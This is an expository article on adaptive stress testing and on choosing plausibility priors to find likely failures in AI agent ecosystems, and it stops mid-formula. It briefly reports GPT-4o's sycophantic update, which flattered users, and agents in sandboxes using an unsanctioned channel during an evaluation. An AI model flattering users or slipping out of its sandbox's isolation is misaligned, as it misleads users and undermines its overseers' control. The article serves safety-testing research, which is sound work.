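# Disturbance models and plausibility priors in the search for failures of agent ecosystems

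## Background: how adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses computer simulation to search for the most likely way a system can fail. Engineers developed it for aircraft collision avoidance and have since applied it to driverless cars, ships and language models that plan a vehicle's movements. The method depends on a disturbance model, a probability distribution over what the system's surroundings may do. Such a distribution exists for encounters between aircraft because radars have recorded millions of hours of flight. No accepted one exists for agent ecosystems, in which many AI agents, run by different parties, act on shared tools, markets or channels together with human users. A tester looking for likely failures in an agent ecosystem therefore has to choose a plausibility prior first, meaning a way to rank events by how credible they are before the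 search begins. A disturbance model is a plausibility prior that uses probabilities.

### Why testers want likely failures

Engineers have several ways to look for failures before a system goes into use. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every case, but it is hard to apply to large systems. Random sampling runs a simulation repeatedly until something goes wrong, which can take a very large number of runs for a mature system. Falsification uses an optimiser to steer the simulation towards failure. It can handle much larger systems than formal verification, but it generally cannot prove that no failure exists.

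In most domains, an optimiser that looks only for failure and has enough freedom can force one that the system could not have avoided, and engineers learn little from it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver, human or automatic, to avoid a collision. The paper's method therefore searches for the most probable failure under a model of how other cars, pilots or sensors behave.

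Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for finding the most likely failure. Its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure, and it can reveal a failure mode, which is a group of many failure paths with the same cause. The bound applies only to single paths, and the most likely path may not belong to the most probable failure mode. Less likely failures can also matter. Even unlikely collisions are important for a fleet of automated cars because it will drive so many miles, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) point out in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

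### The formulation

Lee and colleagues start from a simulator that advances in discrete time steps. It contains the system under test, whose failures the tester seeks, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the system observes the environment and acts. The environment then changes, partly in response to that action and partly because of a disturbance, $x$. A disturbance is any variable of the environment that the search may set, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. The disturbance model, $p(x \mid s)$, gives the probability of $x$ when the simulation is in state $s$, or the probability density if $x$ is continuous. The failure event, $E$, is the set of simulation states that the tester declares to be failures.

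A run of the simulation traces a path from a starting state to an end state at time $T$. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent except through the state, so the likelihood of a path is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. The search has to solve

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E .$$

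In words: among all sequences of disturbances that end in failure, find the one to which the disturbance model gives the highest likelihood.

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so no computer can try them all. Lee and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Here the algorithm acts as an adversary of the system under test. It sets the disturbance at each step and receives the reward

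$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in } E \\ -d & \text{if the run ends outside } E \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every step before the end.} \end{cases}$$

The event reward $R_E$ is a fixed amount for reaching a failure. The miss distance $d$, which the tester defines, measures how close a harmless run came to failing. Subtracting it lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from a run in which nothing happened, which greatly speeds up the search. If $R_E$ is far enough above $-d$, any failure scores higher than any harmless run. Among failures, only likelihood can raise the total, because a severe failure receives the same $R_E$ as a slight one.

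The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the objective is a product of likelihoods. The log of a product equals the sum of the logs, and the log rises whenever its argument rises, so the failure path with the largest sum of log-likelihoods also has the largest likelihood. Suppose two ten-step paths both end in failure. Every step on path A has probability 0.5, while path B has nine steps with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.0001. The natural logs add up to −6.9 for A and −10.2 for B, so the search ranks A higher, and A is about 25 times as likely (0.00098 against 0.000039). A path where the car swerves at the last moment ranks low for the same reason as path B, because one very improbable step outweighs a great deal of normal driving.

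Some applications replace the log-likelihood with a stand-in. Koren and Kochenderfer simulate a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and penalise each movement of the pedestrian by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a value lies from the average in units of the usual spread. This penalty ranks single steps correctly, but it can rank whole paths differently, because the log-likelihood of a normal distribution falls with half the square of the distance. A pedestrian who strays four units once and otherwise walks as expected receives the same total penalty as one who strays one unit on each of four steps, but the second path is about 400 times as likely under the normal distribution.

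### Simulators with hidden states

Many simulators do not let an outside program read their state or set a disturbance directly. The collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. The generator is deterministic, so the same starting number, or seed, always produces the same values. At each step the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from $p(x \mid s)$. To return to an earlier point, the search restarts the run and replays the same seeds. The algorithm is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the sequences tried so far and spends most of its runs on the branches with the highest rewards, but occasionally tries less-visited ones.

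Lee and colleagues call this a seed-action simulator, and the search can use it without access to the state or the disturbance. At every step, the simulator must still output whether a failure has occurred, the miss distance, and the likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ of the disturbance it has just drawn. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies the method to a second aviation problem and also requires the environment to output a transition probability. This requirement can be hard to meet, because a program can produce realistic behaviour even when nobody can compute how probable that behaviour was. Without the likelihood, random seeds would still produce common disturbances more often than rare ones, but the search could not rank two failures by how likely they were.

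Koren and Kochenderfer also require the search to control all the randomness in the simulation, so that the same choices always lead to the same result. Otherwise a replayed path might no longer end in failure.

### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, software that monitors nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when there is a risk of collision. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft at their closest approach, and the disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres that were not governed by an ACAS X instruction.

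Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters of up to 50 steps and found a near collision in 18 of them. In a separate comparison at equal computing time, plain random sampling found none. In one of the 18, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the few seconds between an instruction from ACAS X and the pilot's response, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but too late. The encounter had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which can be used to compare encounters but is not the probability of such an encounter per flight.

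The two-aircraft encounters came from a statistical model that Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built for the US Federal Aviation Administration and described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). They collected data from more than 120 radars over nine months, including about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individually assigned transponder codes. A coarse filter picked out about 5.2 million candidate encounters. They kept 411,867 of these after quality checks and the removal of cases such as formation flights and approaches to parallel runways. Sixteen variables describe each encounter, including airspeed, turn rate, vertical rate and the angle of approach. They fitted two Bayesian networks, which are linked tables of conditional probabilities. One network models the initial situation, and the other models how turn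 rates and vertical rates change from second to second.

Kochenderfer and colleagues add 1 to every count in these tables before they turn counts into probabilities, so no combination gets a probability of zero. Between 10,000 and 18,000 feet, the radars recorded 28,204 encounters, none of them in Class D airspace, the kind that surrounds smaller airports with control towers. The model still gives that combination a probability of 1 in 28,208. If the probability were zero, its logarithm would be minus infinity, and the search could never return a failure that involved that combination. The set of disturbances with nonzero probability is called the support of the prior, and a search can find only failures that arise from disturbances in that set.

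Some parts of the simulation were not based on data of this quality. The pilots' intended manoeuvres came from the radar-based model, but their reactions to ACAS X followed a fixed rule based on an international aviation standard. Pilots complied perfectly, five seconds after an initial instruction and three seconds after later ones. For encounters among three aircraft, Lee and colleagues placed the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, pointed them at its centre, and drew speeds and altitudes uniformly from chosen ranges. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 such encounters. None involved the high turn rates seen in some of the two-aircraft failures, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the encounters.

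They also judged some of the reported failures to be even rarer than their model implied. In several two-aircraft cases, one pilot suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other aircraft just before the two passed. Real pilots receive an early traffic alert that makes such blunders less common, but the simulator left those alerts out. So experts still had to correct the model's estimates of what was likely, even though the field has unusually good records.

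Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, note that aviation regulators and standards bodies make extensive use of simulations with probabilistic models of flight. But Kochenderfer and colleagues warn against applying theirs to unmanned aircraft without special care, because the radar records contained few if any such aircraft.

The general method of adaptive stress testing does not specify how to obtain $p$. Lee and colleagues say that it can come from "expert knowledge" or from data, and Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, say the same of a version for ships. In their experiment, they keep the attacking ships realistic partly through a reward that discourages abrupt changes of course. Koren and colleagues say outright that the method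 "requires accurate models of all actors in the scenario".

### A marketplace of agents

An online market in which software agents buy and sell for people is a simple example of an agent ecosystem, and versions already exist. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market with agents for consumers and agents for businesses. The agents register with a central market, search for services, negotiate by message and complete transactions such as food orders. The AI company Anthropic has tried a small market with real goods. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, reports that 69 employees let agents built on Anthropic's Claude model trade books, sporting goods and household products for them. The agents closed 186 deals over four runs, and no human approved individual deals.

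Suppose a user asks her agent to buy a used bicycle for no more than $200. The agent searches the listings, bargains with sellers' agents that other companies run, and pays. The tester wants to know how the agent might overspend. The parts of the aircraft study apply to this example as follows.

| Part of the formulation | Aircraft study | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | ACAS X | The buyer's agent |
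| Environment | Pilots and aircraft | Users, sellers' agents, other buyers' agents, the market's search and payment software |
| Disturbance | A pilot's turn, climb or descent | The wording of a request, a message from a seller's agent, an update to the model behind an agent |
| Failure event | Two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | The agent has paid more than its user's limit |
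| Miss distance | Distance at closest approach | Dollars left below the limit |
| Disturbance model | Radar-based encounter model | None accepted |

Most of the table is easy to fill in, but the last row is hard because there is no accepted $p(x \mid s)$ for a market like this one. If the buyer's agent offers $180, the disturbance model has to assign a probability to every reply the seller's agent might send, and that reply depends on the model behind the agent and on its owner's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote the instructions for buying and selling agents, and the results of the agents' negotiations varied at least as much as those of negotiations between humans. Who had designed an agent mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more.

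Existing tests of language-model agents do not use a measured distribution. Microsoft filled its market with fully synthetic data so that others could reproduce the experiments. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents at light, medium and heavy settings for software tool failure, with 25 to 30 per cent of calls to a tool failing at the heavy setting. These settings allow agents to be compared under the same conditions, but they are not estimates of how often tools fail in use.

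The likelihood is missing even where researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to language models. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested models that steer a simulated car. Their search could remove a sensor reading, add noise or reword the prompt, and its reward was the resulting change in how undesirable the model's decisions were. The changes along a path add up to the undesirability of the final state, so the total reward does not depend on how probable the path was. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats the loss of every sensor alike, and suggest an extra penalty where some sensors are less likely to fail.

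A tester could keep the original reward and give every disturbance the same probability. Each step would then subtract the same amount from the total, so the search would rank failures with fewer steps higher. In the bicycle example, a seller's agent that opened with a forged notice from the user's bank would rank above one that added a delivery charge in its fourth message.

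## What can vary in an agent ecosystem: agent behaviour, updates and user actions

Several classes of disturbance can make one run of the bicycle market differ from the next. Users word their requests differently, other parties' agents bargain differently, language models' outputs are partly random, tools fail, and companies update the models, prompts and tools behind the agents. To include a class in a disturbance model, a tester has to decide what counts as a single draw from its distribution and then find records of how often each possible draw occurs.

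| Class | One draw | Time scale | Who has data |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | One request, or one user with a goal and a style of writing | Minutes to days | The companies that run the agents, in their conversation logs |
| Other parties' agents | One message, offer or payment | Seconds to minutes | Each operator for its own agents, and the market for messages that pass through it |
| Random sampling inside an agent | One token (a word or part of a word), or one whole response | Fractions of a second to minutes | Anyone who runs the model, and customers of services that reveal token probabilities |
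| Tool faults | One failed call, or one breakdown that spoils many calls | Seconds to weeks | Tool operators in their service logs, and the public in bug reports |
| Updates | One change to a model, prompt or tool | Weeks to months | Providers, and outsiders where they can detect the change |

### The line between system and environment

A tester needs a prior only for what the simulation does not compute. If only the buyer's agent is under test, the tester needs a prior over the messages that sellers' agents send. If the tester counts the sellers' agents as part of the system and runs them in the simulation, the simulation computes those messages, and the tester instead needs a prior over which models the sellers use and what instructions they write. This choice can also change what counts as a failure. When a seller's agent lies about a bicycle's brakes, the lie is a disturbance if only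 the buyer's agent is under test, but it can be the failure itself if the sellers' agents are part of the system.

The wide test requires working copies of other companies' agents. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that comparisons between agents should cover the complete configuration of model, instructions, memory, tools, surrounding software and interaction history. An outside tester can often rent the same model but rarely has the other parts.

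A tester can also draw the line lower, closer to the network that carries the messages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, disturbed the network beneath a group of cooperating agents and recorded what the agents received. When they added a fixed network delay, the receiving agent got a late message in 58.3 per cent of runs and a timeout in 41.7 per cent. Of all 3,600 runs with a network fault, 36 per cent showed no recorded symptom. A tester who simulates the network needs a prior over delays and lost packets, which the simulation turns into late or missing messages. If the tester starts from the messages instead, the prior must cover late and missing messages directly, and the tester has to revise it whenever the software between the network and the messages changes.

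Model updates are part of the environment wherever the line between system and environment is drawn, because staff at the model's provider decide on them and a simulated market does not include those staff.

### Requests, replies and random sampling

A sampled user request can have a new goal or only reword an existing one. *ReliabilityBench* varies the wording. Its light setting swaps synonyms and reorders constraints, and its medium setting adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9 per cent of runs with the original wording and 88.1 per cent at the medium setting. These settings, like the benchmark's settings for tool faults, are not estimates of frequency. A tester would need logs or simulated users to learn how often users write in these ways.

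How another party's agent replies depends on random sampling as well as on its configuration. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the exact probability of the whole response, so random sampling is the only class of disturbance for which a true $p(x \mid s)$ already exists.

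In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

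Ten thousand samples per query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample $k$ answers from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{q(x_i \mid c)}\, h(x_i; c) .$$

Here $c$ is the query, $p$ is the original model's distribution over answers, $q$ is the altered model's, and $h$ is 1 if an automated judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples from the altered model, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

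Each estimate applies to a single query, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a query can shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. The rate of harm in use is the average of $Q(c)$ over the queries that users send, so it still depends on a prior over requests. Angell and colleagues also use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to predict harm on untested queries from the estimates for tested ones. This helps a tester only if the tested queries resemble those that users will send.

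Adaptive stress testing requires replaying a path exactly, which random sampling also makes harder. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling or replaying the random parts of an agent's run. If the tester cannot make the sampling repeatable, the search has to run each sequence of disturbances many times to estimate how likely it is to cause a failure.

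### Tool faults and how tests choose them

Most tests of agents set the rate of tool faults by hand, as *ReliabilityBench* does. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses six rates from 0 to 0.5 for faults such as timeouts, unavailable tools and outdated information. The rate applies to each step that uses a tool, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At a rate of 0.1, a task with ten such steps has a 65 per cent chance of at least one fault.

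Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measured distribution in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between agents and software services. They gathered 57,240 discussion threads, mostly about bugs and proposed changes, from 1,774 public code repositories. A language model classed 14,829 of the threads as possible failures. For 13,824 of these, it identified both the type of fault and whether the fault was permanent, intermittent or transient. The researchers used each combination's share of these 13,824 threads as its probability. For example, an explicit error that recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause has a probability of 0.66, and an intermittent small mistake in a tool's output has a probability of 0.001.

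Numbers like these could be used directly in the reward of adaptive stress testing, where the two faults would contribute −0.4 and −6.8. But they are shares of reported faults, so a tester still needs the rate at which tool calls fail. People also tend to report faults they can reproduce, and permanent faults make up 91 per cent of the profile. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat it as a stress profile.

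The mix changed again when they turned the probabilities into simulated faults. Intermittent and transient faults account for about 9 per cent of the probability but only 9 of the 1,905 simulated faults, or 0.5 per cent. A permanent fault recurs on every later call it applies to, while the schedule for intermittent faults triggers them much less often than the reports imply. Under this mix, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

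Tests of faults in messages between agents do not estimate how often those faults occur. Zhou and colleagues drew up 29 categories of faults and effects from 31 standards and earlier studies. In their main experiment, they scheduled the same number of runs for each of six fault conditions, and 80.2 per cent of the faults that took effect ended in task failure. That figure is an average over six equally weighted conditions, so it would change if some were rarer than others.

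*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose users choose a disturbance by writing a rule, such as "delay the planner's message to the coder by one second", without assigning it a probability. In a group of agents that write software together, that delay lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average, although the median increase was under 7 seconds.

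Chakraborty and colleagues search for weaknesses in language models that steer a simulated car. They freeze the traffic at one moment and change the prompt using a fixed list of nine changes. These include removing sensor readings, adding noise, setting a cautious or an aggressive driving style, removing the worked examples, and shuffling the order of the details. The changes combine into 240 different prompts. The model answers five times for each prompt that the search visits, and the researchers look for changes that make the answers more varied or more dangerous. In exhaustive searches for varied answers, Llama 3.2 3B chose more than two different manoeuvres for about 60 per cent of the prompts, and Qwen 3.0 8B did so for about 24 per cent.

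Of these studies, only the one by Iannillo and colleagues estimates how common different faults are. They use the estimates to draw faults at random and do not search for the most likely failure. None of the studies ranks the failures it finds by likelihood.

### Updates

Updates are few and deliberate, and each one differs from the last, but outsiders can at least estimate how often models change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on hourly queries to 189 endpoints, the internet addresses at which companies offer models to other programs. Over more than four months, the researchers compared the probabilities of the first token and identified 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. If all the endpoints were observed for four months, this is about 0.6 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Two of the providers declined to give details, though one added that it makes changes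 regularly.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that can detect when a model has changed without using token probabilities, which many endpoints do not reveal, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. A disturbance model also needs a probability for each way the agent's behaviour might change, and past changes are a poor guide to those probabilities.

In one well-documented case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The company began the release on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On 28 April it began to restore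 the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update.

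A tester could count this episode as one draw for the update, several for the changes to training, or three for the changes in behaviour within five days (the release, the new system prompt and the return to the old version). OpenAI reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If one of the five was bad, the estimated rate of bad updates is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

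Even that wide interval assumes that the five updates are repeated draws from one distribution, but OpenAI designed each update for its own purposes. After the April episode, it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release, so the failure changed the probability of similar failures later. Such an update can also make other parts of the prior out of date, because earlier records of how agents negotiated describe a different model.

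A tester can avoid choosing a frequency for the update by fixing it in advance. In the bicycle example, the tester could assume that the model behind the buyer's agent has become more agreeable, then search for the most likely way for the agent to overspend. The resulting likelihood is conditional on the update, so the tester cannot use it to rank this failure against one that needs no update.

### Common causes

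An update can change many agents at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI adjusted their shared default, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Such an update is a common cause, and it undermines the simplifying assumption, often made in risk estimates, that separate components fail independently.

Take 20 agents that each misbehave with probability 0.01 on any given day. If they are independent, the probability that all 20 misbehave on the same day is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. Now suppose that on one day in 1,000 a faulty shared update makes each agent misbehave with probability 0.9. To keep each agent's overall rate at 0.01, the rate on ordinary days has to fall slightly, to 0.0091. The probability that all 20 misbehave is now

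$$0.001 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.999 \times 0.0091^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about once in 22 years. Almost all of it comes from the first term. Records of any single agent would show the same rate of 0.01 in both cases.

The difference affects what adaptive stress testing reports. If the model assumes that agents misbehave independently, the log-likelihood of the joint failure is −92, so the search would rank it below almost anything else. If the model includes the common cause, the log-likelihood is −9.0, slightly higher than that of two particular agents misbehaving on the same day by coincidence.

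The formulation by Lee and colleagues can represent this, because it assumes only that disturbances are independent given the state. The state $s$ has to record each agent's model version. If the tester omits it, multiplying the likelihoods counts 20 effects of one update as 20 separate accidents. Prices and other shared conditions belong in the state for the same reason. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in simulated financial markets, points out that agents with correlated behaviour change the market they all respond to, so their errors can compound.

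Different models also make similar mistakes without any update. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their companies and designs differed.

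Some of this agreement may arise because every model is prone to certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou correct for that in a study of 38 models and ten benchmarks, using a measure of shared failure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for complete agreement. They also measured how similar two models' free-form writing was by how well a compression program could exploit patterns the two shared. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Less similar models therefore tended to share fewer failures, but even the least similar pairs averaged above chance.

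Voting among models does not necessarily remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote was correct on 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent.

These results come from exam questions and measure whether models fail on the same inputs. A marketplace tester needs to know how many agents misbehave together, which pairwise correlations do not determine. In the example with 20 agents, the correlation between any two agents' daily misbehaviour is only 0.08. A milder common cause, which strikes on one day in 100 and makes each agent misbehave with probability 0.29, can produce the same correlation and the same overall rate of 0.01. The probability that all 20 misbehave is then about $1.8 \times 10^{-13}$, nearly a billion times lower than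 in the original example. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs information about the common cause, such as which agents share a model and how large an update might be.

### Behaviour that nobody listed

More data can correct a probability that is too high or too low, but a search never tries a disturbance whose probability is zero. Kochenderfer and colleagues avoided zeros by adding 1 to every count, but Iannillo and colleagues calculated probabilities from the raw counts. They found no reports of a small mistake that occurred once and then disappeared, so this fault has a probability of zero in their profile. If they had added 1 to the count for each of the 18 combinations, its probability would have been 1 in 13,842.

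That correction works only for combinations somebody has already listed. The software that Iannillo and colleagues built cannot cut a tool's reply short or leave out part of a result. Zhou and colleagues found such partial content especially hard to notice in messages between agents. In 76.2 per cent of the failures it caused, the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble, compared with 20.7 per cent across all the faults. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their 240 prompts, because the possible phrasings come from "a researcher's imagination". They also leave the actions of other agents over several time steps to future work.

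It may be impossible to list every way that agent behaviour can vary. *FLARE* (2026), a method for testing groups of language-model agents with generated inputs, reports that its developers know of no formal description of the range of behaviour of such groups, or even of a single language model.

The support over text can be very wide, because a language model can give some probability to almost any sequence of tokens. The simulator imposes tighter limits. An agent may propose continuing a negotiation on another message board, but the negotiation cannot move there if the simulated market has no other board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel during an OpenAI evaluation. A simulator that treated the sandboxes as isolated would have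 assigned this zero probability.

Importance sampling has a similar weakness. If the altered model $q$ can never produce a certain harmful answer, the estimate omits that answer and is too low. Angell and colleagues can sample from the original model, so they can prevent this by mixing some of it into $q$, which keeps every answer the original can give possible. A marketplace tester has no model to sample from that covers everything users, companies and their agents might do. The tester can reserve a small probability for "something else", but a simulator cannot run that case until someone specifies it.

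## Why the most likely failure may not be the most probable kind of failure

If a tester trusts the disturbance model completely, the likelihood of the most likely failure path is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other single failure path, as Koren and colleagues point out. But a tester usually also wants to know how often the system will fail and which kind of failure will be most common, and both questions require summing the likelihoods of many paths.

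*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The estimate adds up the probabilities of all the paths $x$ that fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} p(x).$$

If $N$ paths fail and the most likely of them has probability $p_{\max}$, then

$$p_{\max} \;\le\; P_{\text{fail}} \;\le\; N\,p_{\max}.$$

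The upper limit on the probability of failure is useful only when $N$, the number of failure paths, is small, and $N$ usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a negotiation has 20 messages, each of which arrives late with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the deal falls through at the end if at least three were late. The most likely failure paths have exactly three late messages, and each has a probability of 0.00017. The deal falls through in 32 per cent of runs, almost 2,000 times as often, because more than a million paths lead to failure. The upper limit, $N$ times the probability of the most likely failure path, is 175, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

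### One path against many

The same arithmetic can make the search return a failure of a less probable kind. Suppose the buyer's agent in the bicycle market can overspend in two ways. In mode A, a seller's agent sends one particular forged payment notice, a path with a probability of $10^{-4}$. In mode B, a seller's agent adds a fee after both sides have agreed on a price. It can word that message in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of $10^{-6}$. Mode B has a total probability of $10^{-2}$, so it is 100 times as probable as mode A. The search still returns the forged notice, because that path is 100 times as likely as any single path in mode B.

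This comparison depends on how the tester groups paths. If every wording of the fee counted as its own mode, the forged notice would be the most probable mode again. Grouping by cause makes more sense here because one fix, such as making the agent check the total before it pays, would prevent all 10,000 failures.

### Length and units

A path's likelihood also depends on how many steps it has. Three odd steps with probability 0.01 each give a path a probability of $10^{-6}$. Twenty ordinary steps with probability 0.4 each give about $10^{-8}$, so the search ranks the odd path higher. These probabilities are correct for the two exact paths, but ordinary steps tend to have ordinary alternatives. If each of the 20 steps had two equally likely versions that both still led to the failure, about a million paths would end in it, with a total probability of $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2 per cent.

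The same effect occurs in the negotiation with late messages if the deal falls through as soon as the third late message arrives. The most likely failure is then a run that opens with three late messages. Its probability is 0.001, six times that of any single run in which the third late message is the twentieth message overall. But only one failure in 323 starts this way.

For continuous disturbances the bias can reverse, because a probability density can be greater than 1. Suppose a position sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The density at zero error is 4.0 per metre, and its logarithm is +1.4, so every quiet step adds to the reward and the search is biased towards long runs. If the tester records the same errors in centimetres, the density is 0.04 per centimetre and its logarithm is −3.2, so every quiet step subtracts from the reward and the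 search is biased towards short runs.

A change of scale can reorder paths of equal length if it stretches some values more than others, unlike a switch from metres to centimetres, which multiplies every density by the same factor. Suppose a message's delay in seconds has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One bug appears when the delay is 0.3 seconds and another when it is 1.2 seconds.

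| Delay | Density per second | Density per unit of log-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 s | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The first bug is about twice as likely as the second on one scale and about half as likely on the other. Rounding the delays does not settle which is more likely, because the first bug is more likely if the tester counts delays within 0.005 seconds of each value, and the second is more likely if the tester counts delays within 5 per cent. A fixed range of delays has the same probability on either scale. For example, the probability of a delay between one and two seconds is 26 per cent on both. The tester can therefore remove the ambiguity by stating the whole range of delays that triggers each bug and comparing the probabilities of those ranges.

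### When the most likely failure is a good guide

Structural engineers have long used the most likely failure to estimate the total probability of failure. They describe loads and strengths as random variables and convert these into independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then look for the failure point closest to the origin, called the design point, which also has the highest probability density. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) traces the reliability measure based on this point to Hasofer and Lind. The conversion also fixes the units by convention. It replaces the lognormal delay with its logarithm, so the bug at 1.2 seconds ranks first.

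The first-order reliability method replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat one through the design point. If the design point lies at distance $\beta$ from the origin, the estimated failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx \Phi(-\beta),$$

where $\Phi(-\beta)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-\beta$. A distance of 3 gives 0.00135. The estimate is good if the boundary is nearly flat around the design point and no other part of it comes almost as close.

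*FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a case where the failure boundary is a parabola with two design points, 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin. Taken alone, the closer point gives a failure probability of 0.0018. The second adds 0.0010, for a total of 0.0028, and a simulation with 100 million samples gives 0.0030. A tester who stopped at the most likely failure would miss about 40 per cent of the failure probability, even though this problem has only two variables.

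Large deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events, explains when the most likely path dominates. It considers systems that would follow a fixed course without noise, and asks what happens as the noise becomes very weak. In simplified form, the probability of a failure is

$$P_{\text{fail}} \approx C\,e^{-I/\varepsilon},$$

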